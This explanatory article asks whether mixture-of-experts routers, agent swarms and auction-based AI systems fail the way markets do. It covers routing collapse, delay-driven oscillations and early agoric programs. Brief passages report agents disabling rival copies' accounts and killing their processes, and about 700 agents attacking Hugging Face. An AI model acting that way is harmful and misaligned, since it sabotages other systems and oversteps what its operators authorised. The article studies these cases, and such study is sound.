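# Do AI systems built from competing modules crash the way markets do?

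## What are systems of competing modules, and how could one crash?

Many AI systems have several parts that could each do a given piece of work, and a rule that decides which part does it. A module is any part that the system can pick for a piece of work, or that can pick its own work. Three such designs are now common. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component inside a neural network sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks. In an agent swarm, many language model agents work in parallel on one job or in one shared environment. In auction-based orchestration, modules bid for each task, and the system assigns it based on the bids, which may state a price, a confidence level or a plan.

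The modules compete, at least in the sense that one gets work or resources that another could have had. Markets also divide scarce things through many separate choices, and they sometimes break down even when no single trader is at fault. For example, investors copy one another, prices collapse within minutes, or people stockpile goods until shops run out. Whether AI systems fail in the same ways and for the same reasons depends a good deal on what is scarce in them, what signal guides the choices, and whether the modules have their own goals.

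### A token and its experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, many sub-networks called experts sit side by side and a router picks a few of them for each token. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, sets out the steps. The token arrives as a list of numbers, x. The router computes a score s for every expert, which measures how well x fits that expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the experts' weighted outputs to x:

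y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its weight, and both sums run over the chosen experts only. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two are not used for this token. The design is attractive because a model can grow very large while each token uses only a small part of it. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only 8 of 384 experts, and so only 32.6 billion parameters, for each token.

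The experts in such a layer often run on different chips, and each can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a popular expert receives more than it can handle. Tokens are also scarce during training, because an expert learns only from the ones it receives. As Li points out, an expert that isn't chosen for a token receives no gradient (the correction that training applies to each parameter) from it, so unpopular experts may go untrained for a long time. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a router sends nearly all work to a few modules and the rest go almost unused.

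Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce one loss, a measure of the whole model's error. The experts have no goals and gain nothing by receiving a token, so "competition" describes the process only loosely. A self-reinforcing loop can still form without goals, because the score that steers each token depends on where earlier tokens went.

### A coding job and its agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, until it finishes its task or gets stuck. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working on one codebase to write a compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine instructions. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in costs, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel.

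Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains how such a job gets divided, using the example of moving a large codebase from one software framework to another. A coordinator starts several workers, which claim tasks from a shared queue. One worker might take the billing service, update its libraries, change the code, repair the tests that now fail and signal that it is done. It then takes another task, keeping what it has learned. The coordinator collects the finished services and tests them together.

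Tasks in a swarm are scarce in the sense that two agents who take the same one waste effort, even if there are plenty of tasks. Files and computing capacity are scarce too. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor time ran out. So each of the 1,000 agents got its own virtual machine, and they all used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Agents in a swarm decide what to do based on this kind of record of what the others are doing, which contains no prices and often no scores.

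The agents' instructions determine whether they have separate goals. Usually one operator gives them one objective. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, without being told about the other two. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider only agents under one organisation's control, and they still list "mixed motive dynamics" among six main failure modes, in which each agent pursues an objective that is reasonable for it but the joint result is poor.

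### A subtask and its bidders

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built a system that auctions off the steps of a reasoning problem. A planning model first breaks the question into subtasks. For each subtask, the system asks every eligible model how confident it is of success. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so the system corrects each answer with data on how often similar claims proved right. It then computes a bid:

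b = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the model's corrected confidence, and C is its cost, which combines price and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how much cost matters to the operator. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, makes small differences between very confident models count for less. The highest bid wins. For example, suppose γ is 1, an expensive model has a confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and a cheap model has a confidence of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1. At the "quality-first" setting, where β is 0.001, the expensive model wins by 0.90 to 0.80. At the "cost-efficient" setting, where β is 0.5, the cheap model wins by 0.75 to 0.50.

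In *Agora*, only one model gets each subtask and the operator's budget is limited, so there is real scarcity and a real signal. But the models have nothing at stake, because the system computes their bids and the winner gets no payment or other benefit. The same is true in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), where each model's bid is a plan. The system estimates the cost from the plan's length and the model's price, and a jury of all the candidates, including the plan's writer, judges its value.

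Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, say that strategy auctions are not literally a market, because the agents do not price their own chances and costs under a rule that rewards honest bidding. The bidder in their own theoretical model pays a cost c whatever happens and receives its bid b only if it succeeds, which it does with probability π. It therefore expects to earn πb − c and breaks even when b = c/π. With a 60% chance of success and a cost of 30 cents, for example, it has to bid 50 cents to break even. In the auctions they simulated, however, a formula turned the AI models' forecasts into bids, so the profit motive exists only in the theory. A designer could give the models that motive by training or instructing each one to maximise its own earnings, which would make the comparison with a market much closer.

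### Herding, flash crashes and hoarding

Herding means copying other people's choices instead of acting on one's own evidence. For example, an investor might doubt a share's value but buy it because everyone else is buying, and that purchase gives the next investor a reason to buy. Economists model one version of this process as an information cascade.

A flash crash is a fast collapse that is out of proportion to its trigger. It happens through positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. In a market, falling prices set off automatic sales, which push prices down further. The name dates from 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

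Hoarding means holding more of a shared resource than one is using, which denies it to others. In markets it tends to reinforce itself, because people who fear a shortage stockpile, and the stockpiling causes the shortage. Hoarding is easy to confuse with overload, which is demand above capacity, whether or not anyone hoards. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with finite bandwidth, and they flooded it with automatic requests, 30 a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The requests overloaded the system, but they weren't hoarding, because sending a request doesn't mean holding any of the resource.

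Any of these could lead to a systemic crash, in which the whole system stops working because of how its modules interact and not because one module is faulty. The term comes from finance, where "systemic risk" means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025). If a swarm's only coordinator fails and all work stops, the crash is total but not systemic, because one part broke and the rest depended on it. The "reactive loops" in Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns, by contrast, come from interaction. One agent writes down a finding, a second adds a follow-up, the first responds to it, and the exchange uses up tokens without getting any nearer to an answer, even though every message may be sensible. Reid and colleagues make the general point that combining safe agents does not guarantee that the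 group will be safe. A crash, in which the system stops working, also differs from joint misbehaviour, in which agents do harm by acting together. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents did such harm when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, according to an investigation by the research institute METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

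### Failures in training and failures in operation

An MoE model can fail during training or in operation. If its router sends an expert too little data during training, the model's parameters are damaged, and everyone who later uses the model gets a worse one. A failure in operation slows the system, raises its running costs or worsens its output, and it may end as soon as somebody restarts the system or spreads the work differently. Li's catalogue of typical failures includes both kinds. Collapse is mainly a danger during training, while stragglers, the overloaded chips that all the others have to wait for, cause delays in either phase.

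Swarms and auctions mostly use models that have finished training, so almost all of their failures happen while the system is running. *Agora* is a partial exception because its correction of the models' confidence can keep learning from new results, and a bad correction would carry over into later auctions.

Share prices recovered the same afternoon in the 2010 flash crash, whereas an expert that never learned anything stays useless until someone trains the model further.

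### When a resemblance counts as inheritance

Even when the results look similar, a system of competing modules fails the way a market does only if the same causal loop is present and changing that loop changes the outcome.

Common-cause correlation can look very much like herding. It occurs when agents act alike because they share training, design or inputs, without observing one another. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Common-cause correlation is the likelier explanation, because the agents all started at the same moment and ran on the same model. If the experiment were rerun with the agents' activity hidden from each other and they still converged on the name, that would rule out observation as the cause.

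Hoarding is a harder case. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, let agents coordinate through a shared file, with locks to stop two of them from taking the same task. Agents held the locks for too long or never released them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. This fits the definition of hoarding well enough, but the market loop is less obvious. The agents failed to release locks, which is different from keeping them for fear of a shortage, and Cursor found that the locks were a bottleneck even when they worked correctly. The case for inheritance would be much stronger if agents held locks longer when locks seemed harder to get.

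A workable definition of "the same causal loop" requires the same roles: something that the modules respond to, their response, and a way for the responses to change what the modules meet next. A looser definition, such as "more leads to more", would treat a microphone squealing beside its loudspeaker as the same loop as a bank run, while one that required brokers and share prices would rule out every AI system from the start. With the roles identified, an experimenter can cut one of the links between them and see whether the failure goes away.

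This strictness is useful because a market remedy carries over to AI systems only if they have the same feedback loop. Stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall because the pause interrupts the selling. A pause would not help 30 agents that share a model and start from the same idea.

What would count as a case differs from one architecture to the next:

| | Herding | Flash crash | Hoarding |
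|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixture-of-experts** | The router favours an expert because earlier tokens went there, although another expert would do better | A small shift in routing sets off larger shifts, and the model's performance collapses | An expert keeps capacity that it does not use while tokens overflow elsewhere |
| **Agent swarm** | Agents drop their own findings because they see that others chose differently | One agent's error or retry provokes more of the same until the whole job stalls | Agents keep locks, machines or claimed tasks idle while others wait |
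| **Auction** | Bidders move towards the bids they can see, against their own estimates | One failed task or extreme bid sets off a chain of others, and allocation breaks down | A bidder wins more tasks than it can work on, and the tasks sit idle |

Some of these cells will be hard to fill. An expert in an MoE layer cannot fear a shortage, so only the software that assigns experts to chips could hoard capacity the way a market participant does. Herding in the strict sense requires modules that can observe one another's choices, which is possible for agents on a shared forum but not for the bidders in *Agora*, because they state their confidence in separate queries.

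## What happened in early programs built like markets?

Programs whose parts trade with one another existed long before language models. Their "agents" were small pieces of ordinary code, and in some programs they could earn money, lose it and go broke. Those programs are a better test of the market comparison than *Agora*, where the winner of an auction gains nothing.

### A proposal to let programs trade

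Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed running whole computer systems as markets. The owners of processor time and memory would charge the programs that used these resources. Each program would pass its costs on to whoever had asked for its services, perhaps adding a profit, until the bill reached a human user. Miller and Drexler called such a system "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace.

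Their main argument was that an operating system that divides up a machine by fixed rules has no way to identify which of a thousand programs has the most valuable use for the next slice of time. Prices carry some of that information. A program that only checks whether its output sells for more than its inputs cost will usually do something useful for the rest of the system, even with no other information about it. For example, a program can store a result or recompute it for each request. By the rule in *Markets and Computation*, it should store the result if storage costs less than the expected number of requests times the cost of recomputing. With five expected requests an hour and a recomputing cost of 1 unit per request, it stores the result when memory costs 3 units an hour. If scarcity raises the rent to 6, it deletes the result, which frees the memory.

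Charging for resources also gives programs a reason not to hoard them. Many computers use a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn at the processor. A program that competes with one other process gets half the processor time if it runs as a single process and 90% if it splits itself into nine. Its rivals can do the same, so *Markets and Computation* treats the scheduler as a commons that selfish programs will overuse. A program that has to pay for processor time gains nothing by splitting, and one that has to pay rent for memory loses money by holding it idle.

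Miller and Drexler expected such markets to produce, among other things, a trade in software components that charge per use and, eventually, increasingly intelligent behaviour that no one had designed. Because negotiation and accounting use resources, they also predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", like firms in the human economy. Their evidence came mostly from economics, but they could also point to a few simple experiments in which traders with very little information, human or software, had quickly found efficient prices.

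Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built Spawn, a working market for computer time, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, which gave bidders a reason to bid what the time was worth to them. If there was only one bidder, the time was free. A large job divided its budget among its subtasks, and no subtask could create or destroy money. On up to nine machines, Spawn ran at about 90% of the speed that the same machines would have reached without a market, and competing jobs got processor time roughly in proportion to their funding.

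A market inside a computer can do what its designers want, at least on a small scale. Waldspurger and colleagues were still uneasy about larger markets. The wide differences in people's opinions and ways of deciding may help keep human economies stable, but programs can be nearly identical and decide thousands of times faster. Three of the five researchers had already studied how such agents behave when their information is out of date.

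### Old news about crowding

*The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988) models many agents that share two resources, such as two computers. At random moments, each agent reconsiders its choice and takes the resource that looks better. The agents respond to how well each resource performs, which depends on how many others are using it, and the model has no prices. The agents' information about performance is delayed.

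Suppose that resource 1 is slightly too crowded. Agents start to leave, and after a while the crowd is the right size. But the reports still describe the earlier crowd, so agents go on leaving. By the time the reports show that resource 1 is nearly empty, too many have left, and they all start coming back. In symbols,

df/dt = a(r(f(t − d)) − f)

Here f is the share of agents using resource 1, r is the share that would prefer it, a is the rate at which an agent reconsiders, and d is the delay. If 70% would prefer resource 1 but only 50% use it, f rises at a speed of 0.2a. Youssefmir and Huberman write the same equation in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, with α, ρ and τ in place of a, r and d.

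At balance, the share that prefers resource 1 equals the share that uses it. Let x be a small departure from that point, and let r have slope −b there. If b is 2, for instance, one extra percentage point of crowding puts off two percentage points of agents. Near balance the equation becomes

dx/dt = −a(x(t) + b x(t − d))

Solutions have the form e^(λt), where λ must satisfy

λ = −a(1 + b e^(−λd))

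A departure dies out if the real part of every such λ is negative, and grows if any is positive. Without delay, λ is simply −a(1 + b), which is always negative, so the balance is stable however sharply the agents react. With delay, the border between dying out and growing is where λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, and x swings forever at the same size. Putting this into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

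cos(ωd) = −1/b and sin(ωd) = ω/(ab)

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to one, so ω = a√(b² − 1), and the delay at which oscillation starts is

d = arccos(−1/b) / (a√(b² − 1))

If b is less than 1, no such delay exists, because a cosine cannot be below −1. With a = 1 and b = 2, the arccosine is 2.09 and the square root is 1.73, so d is about 1.21. If agents reconsider once a minute on average, the balance becomes unstable when their information is more than 73 seconds old. At that threshold, a full swing takes about 3.6 minutes.

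This calculation covers only small departures, so simulations are needed for large ones. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman ran them in 1989 and, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), showed that the simulations matched the equation. They found lasting oscillations and chaos, in which the share follows fixed rules but never settles into a repeating pattern. They also found metastable states, in which the system stays for a long time in a condition that is not its final one. Such states are possible when a resource gets better as more agents use it, because there can then be more than one balance, and an agent gains nothing by being the only one to leave the worse one.

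In an example from Youssefmir and Huberman, agents choose between two resources. If f is the share of agents using resource 1, each user of resource 1 gets a payoff of 4 + 7f − 5.333f², and each user of resource 2 gets 7 − 3(1 − f). The two payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when 75% of agents use resource 1, and this is also the highest average payoff the agents can get. The agents see the payoffs with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.25. These values make b about 3.4, and for a = 1 oscillation starts at a delay of 0.57. Nearly all the agents began with a delay of 5, and the share using resource 1 swung chaotically.

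If the error is four times as large, b falls to about 0.7 and no delay can make the balance unstable. The share using resource 1 then settles at 62% instead of the optimal 75%, and the average payoff drops by only about 2%. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports the same effect in a related model, where more uncertainty or more diversity among the agents steadied them regardless of the delay. This supports the worry about Spawn, because agents that are precise and all alike react most sharply to old information, and those sharp reactions cause the swings.

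The remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) is to reward agents whose strategies work, which can also create diversity. This calmed the system in the example above. But when Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents with these rewards, sudden bursts of instability interrupted the calm. Many mixtures of strategies keep the system in balance, and the agents drifted at random from one to another until they reached a mixture that did not. Youssefmir and Huberman speculate that something similar explains why volatile days in share and currency markets come in clusters.

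Even so, these swings are neither herding nor a flash crash. Each agent tries to avoid the crowd, and they crowd together only because they all act on the same old report. A flash crash also needs positive feedback, while the feedback here is negative, since crowding drives agents away. This feedback does harm because it arrives late. The swings are closer to a farm cycle known in economics, in which high pork prices lead farmers to raise more pigs, which all reach the market together and drive the price down. But delayed negative feedback is not specific to markets. *Technical Appendix 11d*, written for students of biological circuits, derives the same threshold for a gene that represses itself after a delay.

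The problem continued after the 1980s. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) describes it as a risk for any distributed system in which nobody is in charge and status information arrives late, even if every agent's decision is reasonable.

### An economy that learned to stack blocks

Spawn's market divided a resource among programs that people had written, while Eric Baum's Hayek Machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, used a market to produce the programs themselves. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each agent is a short program with some money. The agents face a puzzle that takes many steps and gives a reward only at the end, and they hold an auction before each step. Each agent works out what it would do next and how much the resulting position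 would be worth, then bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves, and owns the puzzle until another agent buys it.

One recorded run on the puzzle Rush Hour shows how the money moves. The player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out, and the reward for this instance was 13.

| Auction | Winner | Paid | Received | Profit |
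|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

The first three agents did not receive the reward, but each profited because it left the puzzle in a state that the next agent would pay more for. The last agent bought the puzzle from itself and bid a little too much, so it lost money on this instance, though it was profiting on others.

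Wealth determines which agents survive. A rich agent creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it starting capital and takes a share of its profits. An agent whose money falls below its starting capital disappears. Agents also pay a tiny tax for every instruction they run, which favours efficient code.

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this scheme's success to a few rules. Everything must have an owner, and here a single agent owns the whole puzzle at any time. Trades must be voluntary, so an owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Whatever one agent pays, another must receive, so trades only move money around. If every agent accepts only profitable trades, a newcomer can therefore get rich only by bringing in more reward from outside. Agents that trade at a loss go broke. The rules also discourage hoarding, because an agent that buys the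 puzzle and keeps it until time runs out loses what it paid.

In the main test, Blocks World, the program sees a stack of coloured blocks and has to copy it using blocks from three other stacks, moving one block at a time. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with a 200-block stack, using hundreds of agents in sequence. A few agents specialised in removing wrong blocks, about a thousand in adding right ones, and some in declaring the job finished.

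That run used a hand-written function that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the stack are already correct. Without it, the system solved stacks of about 50 blocks. Other methods did much worse. A neural network reached four blocks without the function and eight with it, and after reaching eight its performance repeatedly crashed and recovered. That network had no competing agents, so learning systems that aren't built like markets can crash too.

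When Baum and Durdanovic broke their own rules, the economy stopped working:

- **Creating money.** In some runs new agents brought in money from outside, and more than once a bug in the code created some. The agents quickly learned to exploit the free money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared.
- **Losing money.** When the tax was above about one hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, money drained away faster than rewards replaced it, and the economy collapsed to essentially random agents.
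- **Weakening ownership.** In one set of runs a lottery picked the winner of each auction, with chances in proportion to the bids. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

The lottery is the clearest of these experiments because only the rule for choosing the winning bidder changed. But that rule affects more than ownership. Suppose that 100 agents bid 1 each and one agent bids 10. The high bidder always wins under the normal rule, but wins only 9% of the time in the lottery. The lottery therefore stops an owner from keeping the puzzle and also gives most turns to agents whose lower bids reflect worse expected results. Bad moves alone may have caused some of the damage. The evidence on money is thinner because the paper describes the outcome of each of those runs in only a sentence or two and gives no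 scores.

John Holland's classifier systems, an earlier design in which many small rules act at once and share any reward, rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic blame weak ownership for this too, because a rule could profit just by being active when the reward was paid, even if its action did harm.

### Delay, accounting or competition?

The oscillations need both delay and competition. The balance is stable for any b when the delay is zero, and it is stable at any delay when crowding makes no difference to the agents, because b is then zero. In this model, competition did not destabilize the balance when information was fresh, so delay is the more useful cause to address.

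The Hayek Machine's agents look at the current state of the puzzle before they bid, so old information can't explain what went wrong. The agents competed just as hard in the runs with leaking or free money as in the good ones. The difference was what the rules paid them for. These collapses fit the definition of a systemic crash, since no single agent was faulty. Something fairly similar happens in human economies, where people will put effort into collecting free money if someone offers it. Most modern auctions among language models don't keep accounts of agents' money, so they can't fail in this way.

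In one case, competition itself seems to have caused a failure, though a less dramatic one than a crash. An agent in the Hayek Machine survives only if, on average, the next agent bids more than it did. A human programmer might well give the highest bid to the step that should come first and lower bids to later steps. That program would be correct, but its first agent would go broke. Baum and Durdanovic report that, because of this, an earlier version of the machine could solve large Blocks World problems only if it was also rewarded for partial progress. Competition ruled out programs that would have worked, even though the machine's money was sound and its information was current.

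## Why do mixture-of-experts routers collapse onto a few experts?

Routers collapse onto a few experts through positive feedback. An expert that receives more tokens learns more, so the router sends it still more. In Huberman and Hogg's model, by contrast, crowding drove agents away, and the load swung because agents learned of the crowding late. The feedback in routing doesn't require a delay, money or goals.

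### How an early lead grows

In top-k routing, the model runs only the k highest-scoring experts for each token. Training traces the model's error back through only the parameters that took part in the prediction, so the other experts learn nothing from that token.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*. An expert's average gradient equals its probability of being chosen times its average gradient on the tokens it processes. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts per token, an expert with an even share processes 6.25% of tokens, so it learns from 62,500 of every million. An expert with a 0.1% share learns from 1,000.

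The mixture of experts of 1991 didn't have this problem, because it usually ran every expert on every input. Li credits Noam Shazeer and colleagues with bringing top-k routing to very large networks in 2017, and Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, trace the term "routing collapse" to the same paper. They describe how the gap opens:

1. The router and the experts start with random parameters, so some experts get higher scores before any learning has happened.
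2. Those experts receive more tokens, and larger and more frequent corrections, so they become useful sooner.
3. Training also adjusts the router to reduce the model's error, so the router raises the scores of the experts that are already useful.
4. The higher scores bring in more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

Pavlitska and colleagues trained a small image classifier with eight experts, and its router concentrated on a few of them even though training included a penalty for uneven use. When they trained the classifier to withstand deliberately misleading images, some of the overused experts withstood them better on their own than the whole model did.

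*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes the same loop and reports that the earliest MoE layers were the most prone to uneven load. To interrupt the loop early, the developers added random noise to the router at the start of training, so that more experts were used before the router settled on a few. The load evened out much faster, and the model's error also fell faster at first.

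The closest market parallel is a company that gets better with practice, so each early order makes the next one easier to win. Herding is a poor comparison because the router isn't setting evidence aside to follow a crowd. The expert it favours may be the best one at that moment, but the router has no information about how good the others would have become with the same practice.

### A model with two experts

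Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts and works out when a small lead grows. Each expert i has a score rᵢ, and the router picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / (exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T))

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. If T is high, the choice is close to a coin toss, and if T is low, the higher score nearly always wins. After each choice, both scores change:

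new rᵢ = rᵢ + η(a cᵢ − g rᵢ + bᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the router chose expert i and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement a is the reward for being chosen. The forgetting rate g, which Kiselev writes as γ, pulls every score back towards zero. The term bᵢ is a constant advantage expert i may have from the data or the design, and η is a small step size.

When the steps are small, the randomness averages out and each score follows drᵢ/dt = a pᵢ − g rᵢ + bᵢ. Let y = r₁ − r₂ be the first expert's lead and h = b₁ − b₂ its constant advantage. The difference between the two probabilities is exactly tanh(y/2T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

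dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − g y + h

The first term widens a lead and the second shrinks it. Suppose neither expert has a constant advantage, so h = 0. For a small lead, tanh(y/2T) is almost equal to y/2T, and the equation becomes dy/dt = (a/2T − g)y. A small lead therefore shrinks to zero if a is below 2gT and grows if a is above it. It cannot grow forever, because tanh levels off at 1 while the forgetting term gy keeps increasing with the lead.

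With g = 0.1 and T = 1, for example, the threshold is a = 0.2. At a = 0.3, the lead stops growing when y = 3 tanh(y/2), which happens at about 2.58. One expert then gets 93% of the tokens and the other 7%. Chance decides which one wins. The load becomes very uneven soon after a passes the threshold:

| Reinforcement a | Where the load settles |
|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | 50% to 50% |
| 0.21 | 69% to 31% |
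| 0.25 | 86% to 14% |
| 0.30 | 93% to 7% |
| 0.40 | 98% to 2% |

### Why removing the cause may not restore balance

Suppose a is 0.3 and the early training data favour the first expert, with h = 0.05. The first expert ends up with 96% of the tokens. If the data then change and h falls to zero, its share drops only to 93%, because its existing lead keeps its share high. If a had been 0.15, the load would have returned to 50% each.

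This dependence on history is called hysteresis. According to Kiselev's formula, the lead survives until the bias against the favourite exceeds

H = 2gT(sinh q cosh q − q), where cosh q = √(a/2gT)

For a = 0.3, q is 0.66 and H is about 0.042, so a bias of 0.04 towards the second expert still leaves the first with about 80% of the tokens. A bias slightly above 0.042 makes the load jump, and the second expert ends up with 96%. A constant bias can therefore only replace one uneven state with another. To restore an even split, a designer has to lower a, or raise g or T, until a is at most 2gT. Kiselev interprets engineers' penalties for uneven load as changes of this kind.

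For N experts, an even load becomes unstable to small leads at a = NgT, which is 25.6 with 256 experts, g = 0.1 and T = 1. Kiselev doesn't work out the other states of a layer with many experts, but a large lead can sustain itself well below that threshold. At a = 2, an expert that already gets nearly every token has a score of about 20 while the others are near zero, which is enough to keep nearly every token. Such a layer would be stable both when balanced and when collapsed, so a large enough disturbance could move it permanently from one state to the other.

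Kiselev simulated the two-expert rule with batches of tokens and found that the load depended on its history. The gap between the two switching points widened as *a* increased, which matches the formula. In the runs without bias, imbalance appeared at somewhat lower temperatures than predicted, because a lead grows very slowly near the threshold and the runs were too short to show it.

He also trained three small models in which he could impose a bias towards one expert:

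- **Affine experts.** Two experts that can each draw only a straight line had to fit a curve made of two roughly straight pieces. With little bias, the router gave each expert one piece. With a strong bias, one expert got everything and the error rose.
- **Hard top-1 routing.** When the router ran only the expert with the higher score, the load went almost entirely to one expert as soon as the bias was fairly large. A penalty on uneven use delayed this.
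- **Handwritten digits.** As the bias grew, the load became more uneven and the model recognised fewer digits. With the penalty, accuracy did not fall in the same way.

Kiselev deliberately gave each digit expert only four units in its middle layer. A larger expert could have solved the whole task alone, so collapse would hardly have affected accuracy.

The equation covers only two experts, and these are toy models. Kiselev didn't test the formula for H on hard top-1 routing, where the router can get stuck in regions that are much harder to escape than the smooth equation suggests. The trained models also don't provide a value for a or g, so we can't yet use the threshold to predict when a real router will collapse. Because he imposed the bias, these three models are better evidence that bias causes collapse than that a tiny lead grows by itself.

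Another theory gives more reason to expect recovery. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) studies experts that keep learning until the error is gone. The router's scores change only while there is an error to correct, so they stop changing before any expert's probability reaches zero. In Kiselev's model, by contrast, the favoured expert receives the same reward forever, even if it has nothing left to learn.

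An expert with a probability above zero may still go a long time without receiving tokens. Xu and colleagues show that its recovery time depends on how much the training signal weakens as its probability shrinks. If the signal doesn't weaken, an expert that starts at 0.01% takes only a few times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. If the signal weakens in proportion to the probability, the expert that starts at 0.01% takes about 100 times as long.

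They also trained a small language model with eight experts per layer and no penalty on uneven use. They lowered one expert in a layer to an average probability of between 0.5% and 4%, then measured how many training steps it took to return to 5%, stopping at 1,024. The average was 796 steps, counting experts that had not recovered as 1,024, so at least some recovered without help. When the researchers removed part of the difference in training signal between that expert and its main competing expert, the average rose by 44 steps.

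This makes permanent collapse less certain than Kiselev's equation suggests. But the theory of Xu and colleagues assumes that every expert contributes to every output in proportion to its probability, whereas under top-k routing the experts that aren't selected contribute nothing. Training can also end before an expert recovers, in which case that expert is no use to the finished model.

### Collapse in large training runs

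The clearest case in a large language model comes from the company Arcee AI, whose Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and uses 4 of 256 experts per token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, say that the first few runs began well, with a roughly even load. Later the load became more and more uneven, and some experts collapsed. The team tracked this with a number called MaxVio:

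MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

MaxVio is 2 when the busiest expert gets three times the average load. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then climbed suddenly, even though the team was already using a method to balance the load. The model's loss and test results stopped improving.

The team lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction) and made two other targeted changes. Each helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the team made six changes at once, including a new balancing method, more precise arithmetic and three more ordinary layers before the first MoE layer. After that, the load stayed even, and the final run trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in the training error). A sudden climb after a long calm is roughly what Kiselev's model would predict,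 but nobody knows which of the six changes broke the loop.

*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) provides more controlled evidence by varying the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of data used for each correction. At a learning rate of 0.05, the router's choices stayed concentrated despite a balancing penalty. At 0.01, a run with a batch size of 384 recovered from an early concentration, while runs with batch sizes of 96 and 24 became much more concentrated later. Kiselev's equation does not capture this risk, because in it the step size changes how fast the load moves but not where it settles.

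Reports seldom count unused experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) comes close by reporting an "effective" number of experts for a small model that uses 26 of 512 experts per token. This number is lower the more unevenly the router spreads its tokens. In one layer, a version with no balancing penalty used the equivalent of only 28 experts. Since every token needs 26, the router was choosing almost the same set each time. The collapse wasted most of the layer's capacity, but it didn't stop the training run, and the model did nearly as well as an ordinary one without experts. Light balancing raised the effective number to about 470.

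An uneven load doesn't always mean waste, however. He and colleagues removed experts from two trained language models whose routers strongly favoured a few of them. When they kept the most used 75% of the experts, performance still fell by more than 10%, so some of the rarely used experts had learned things that were important to performance.

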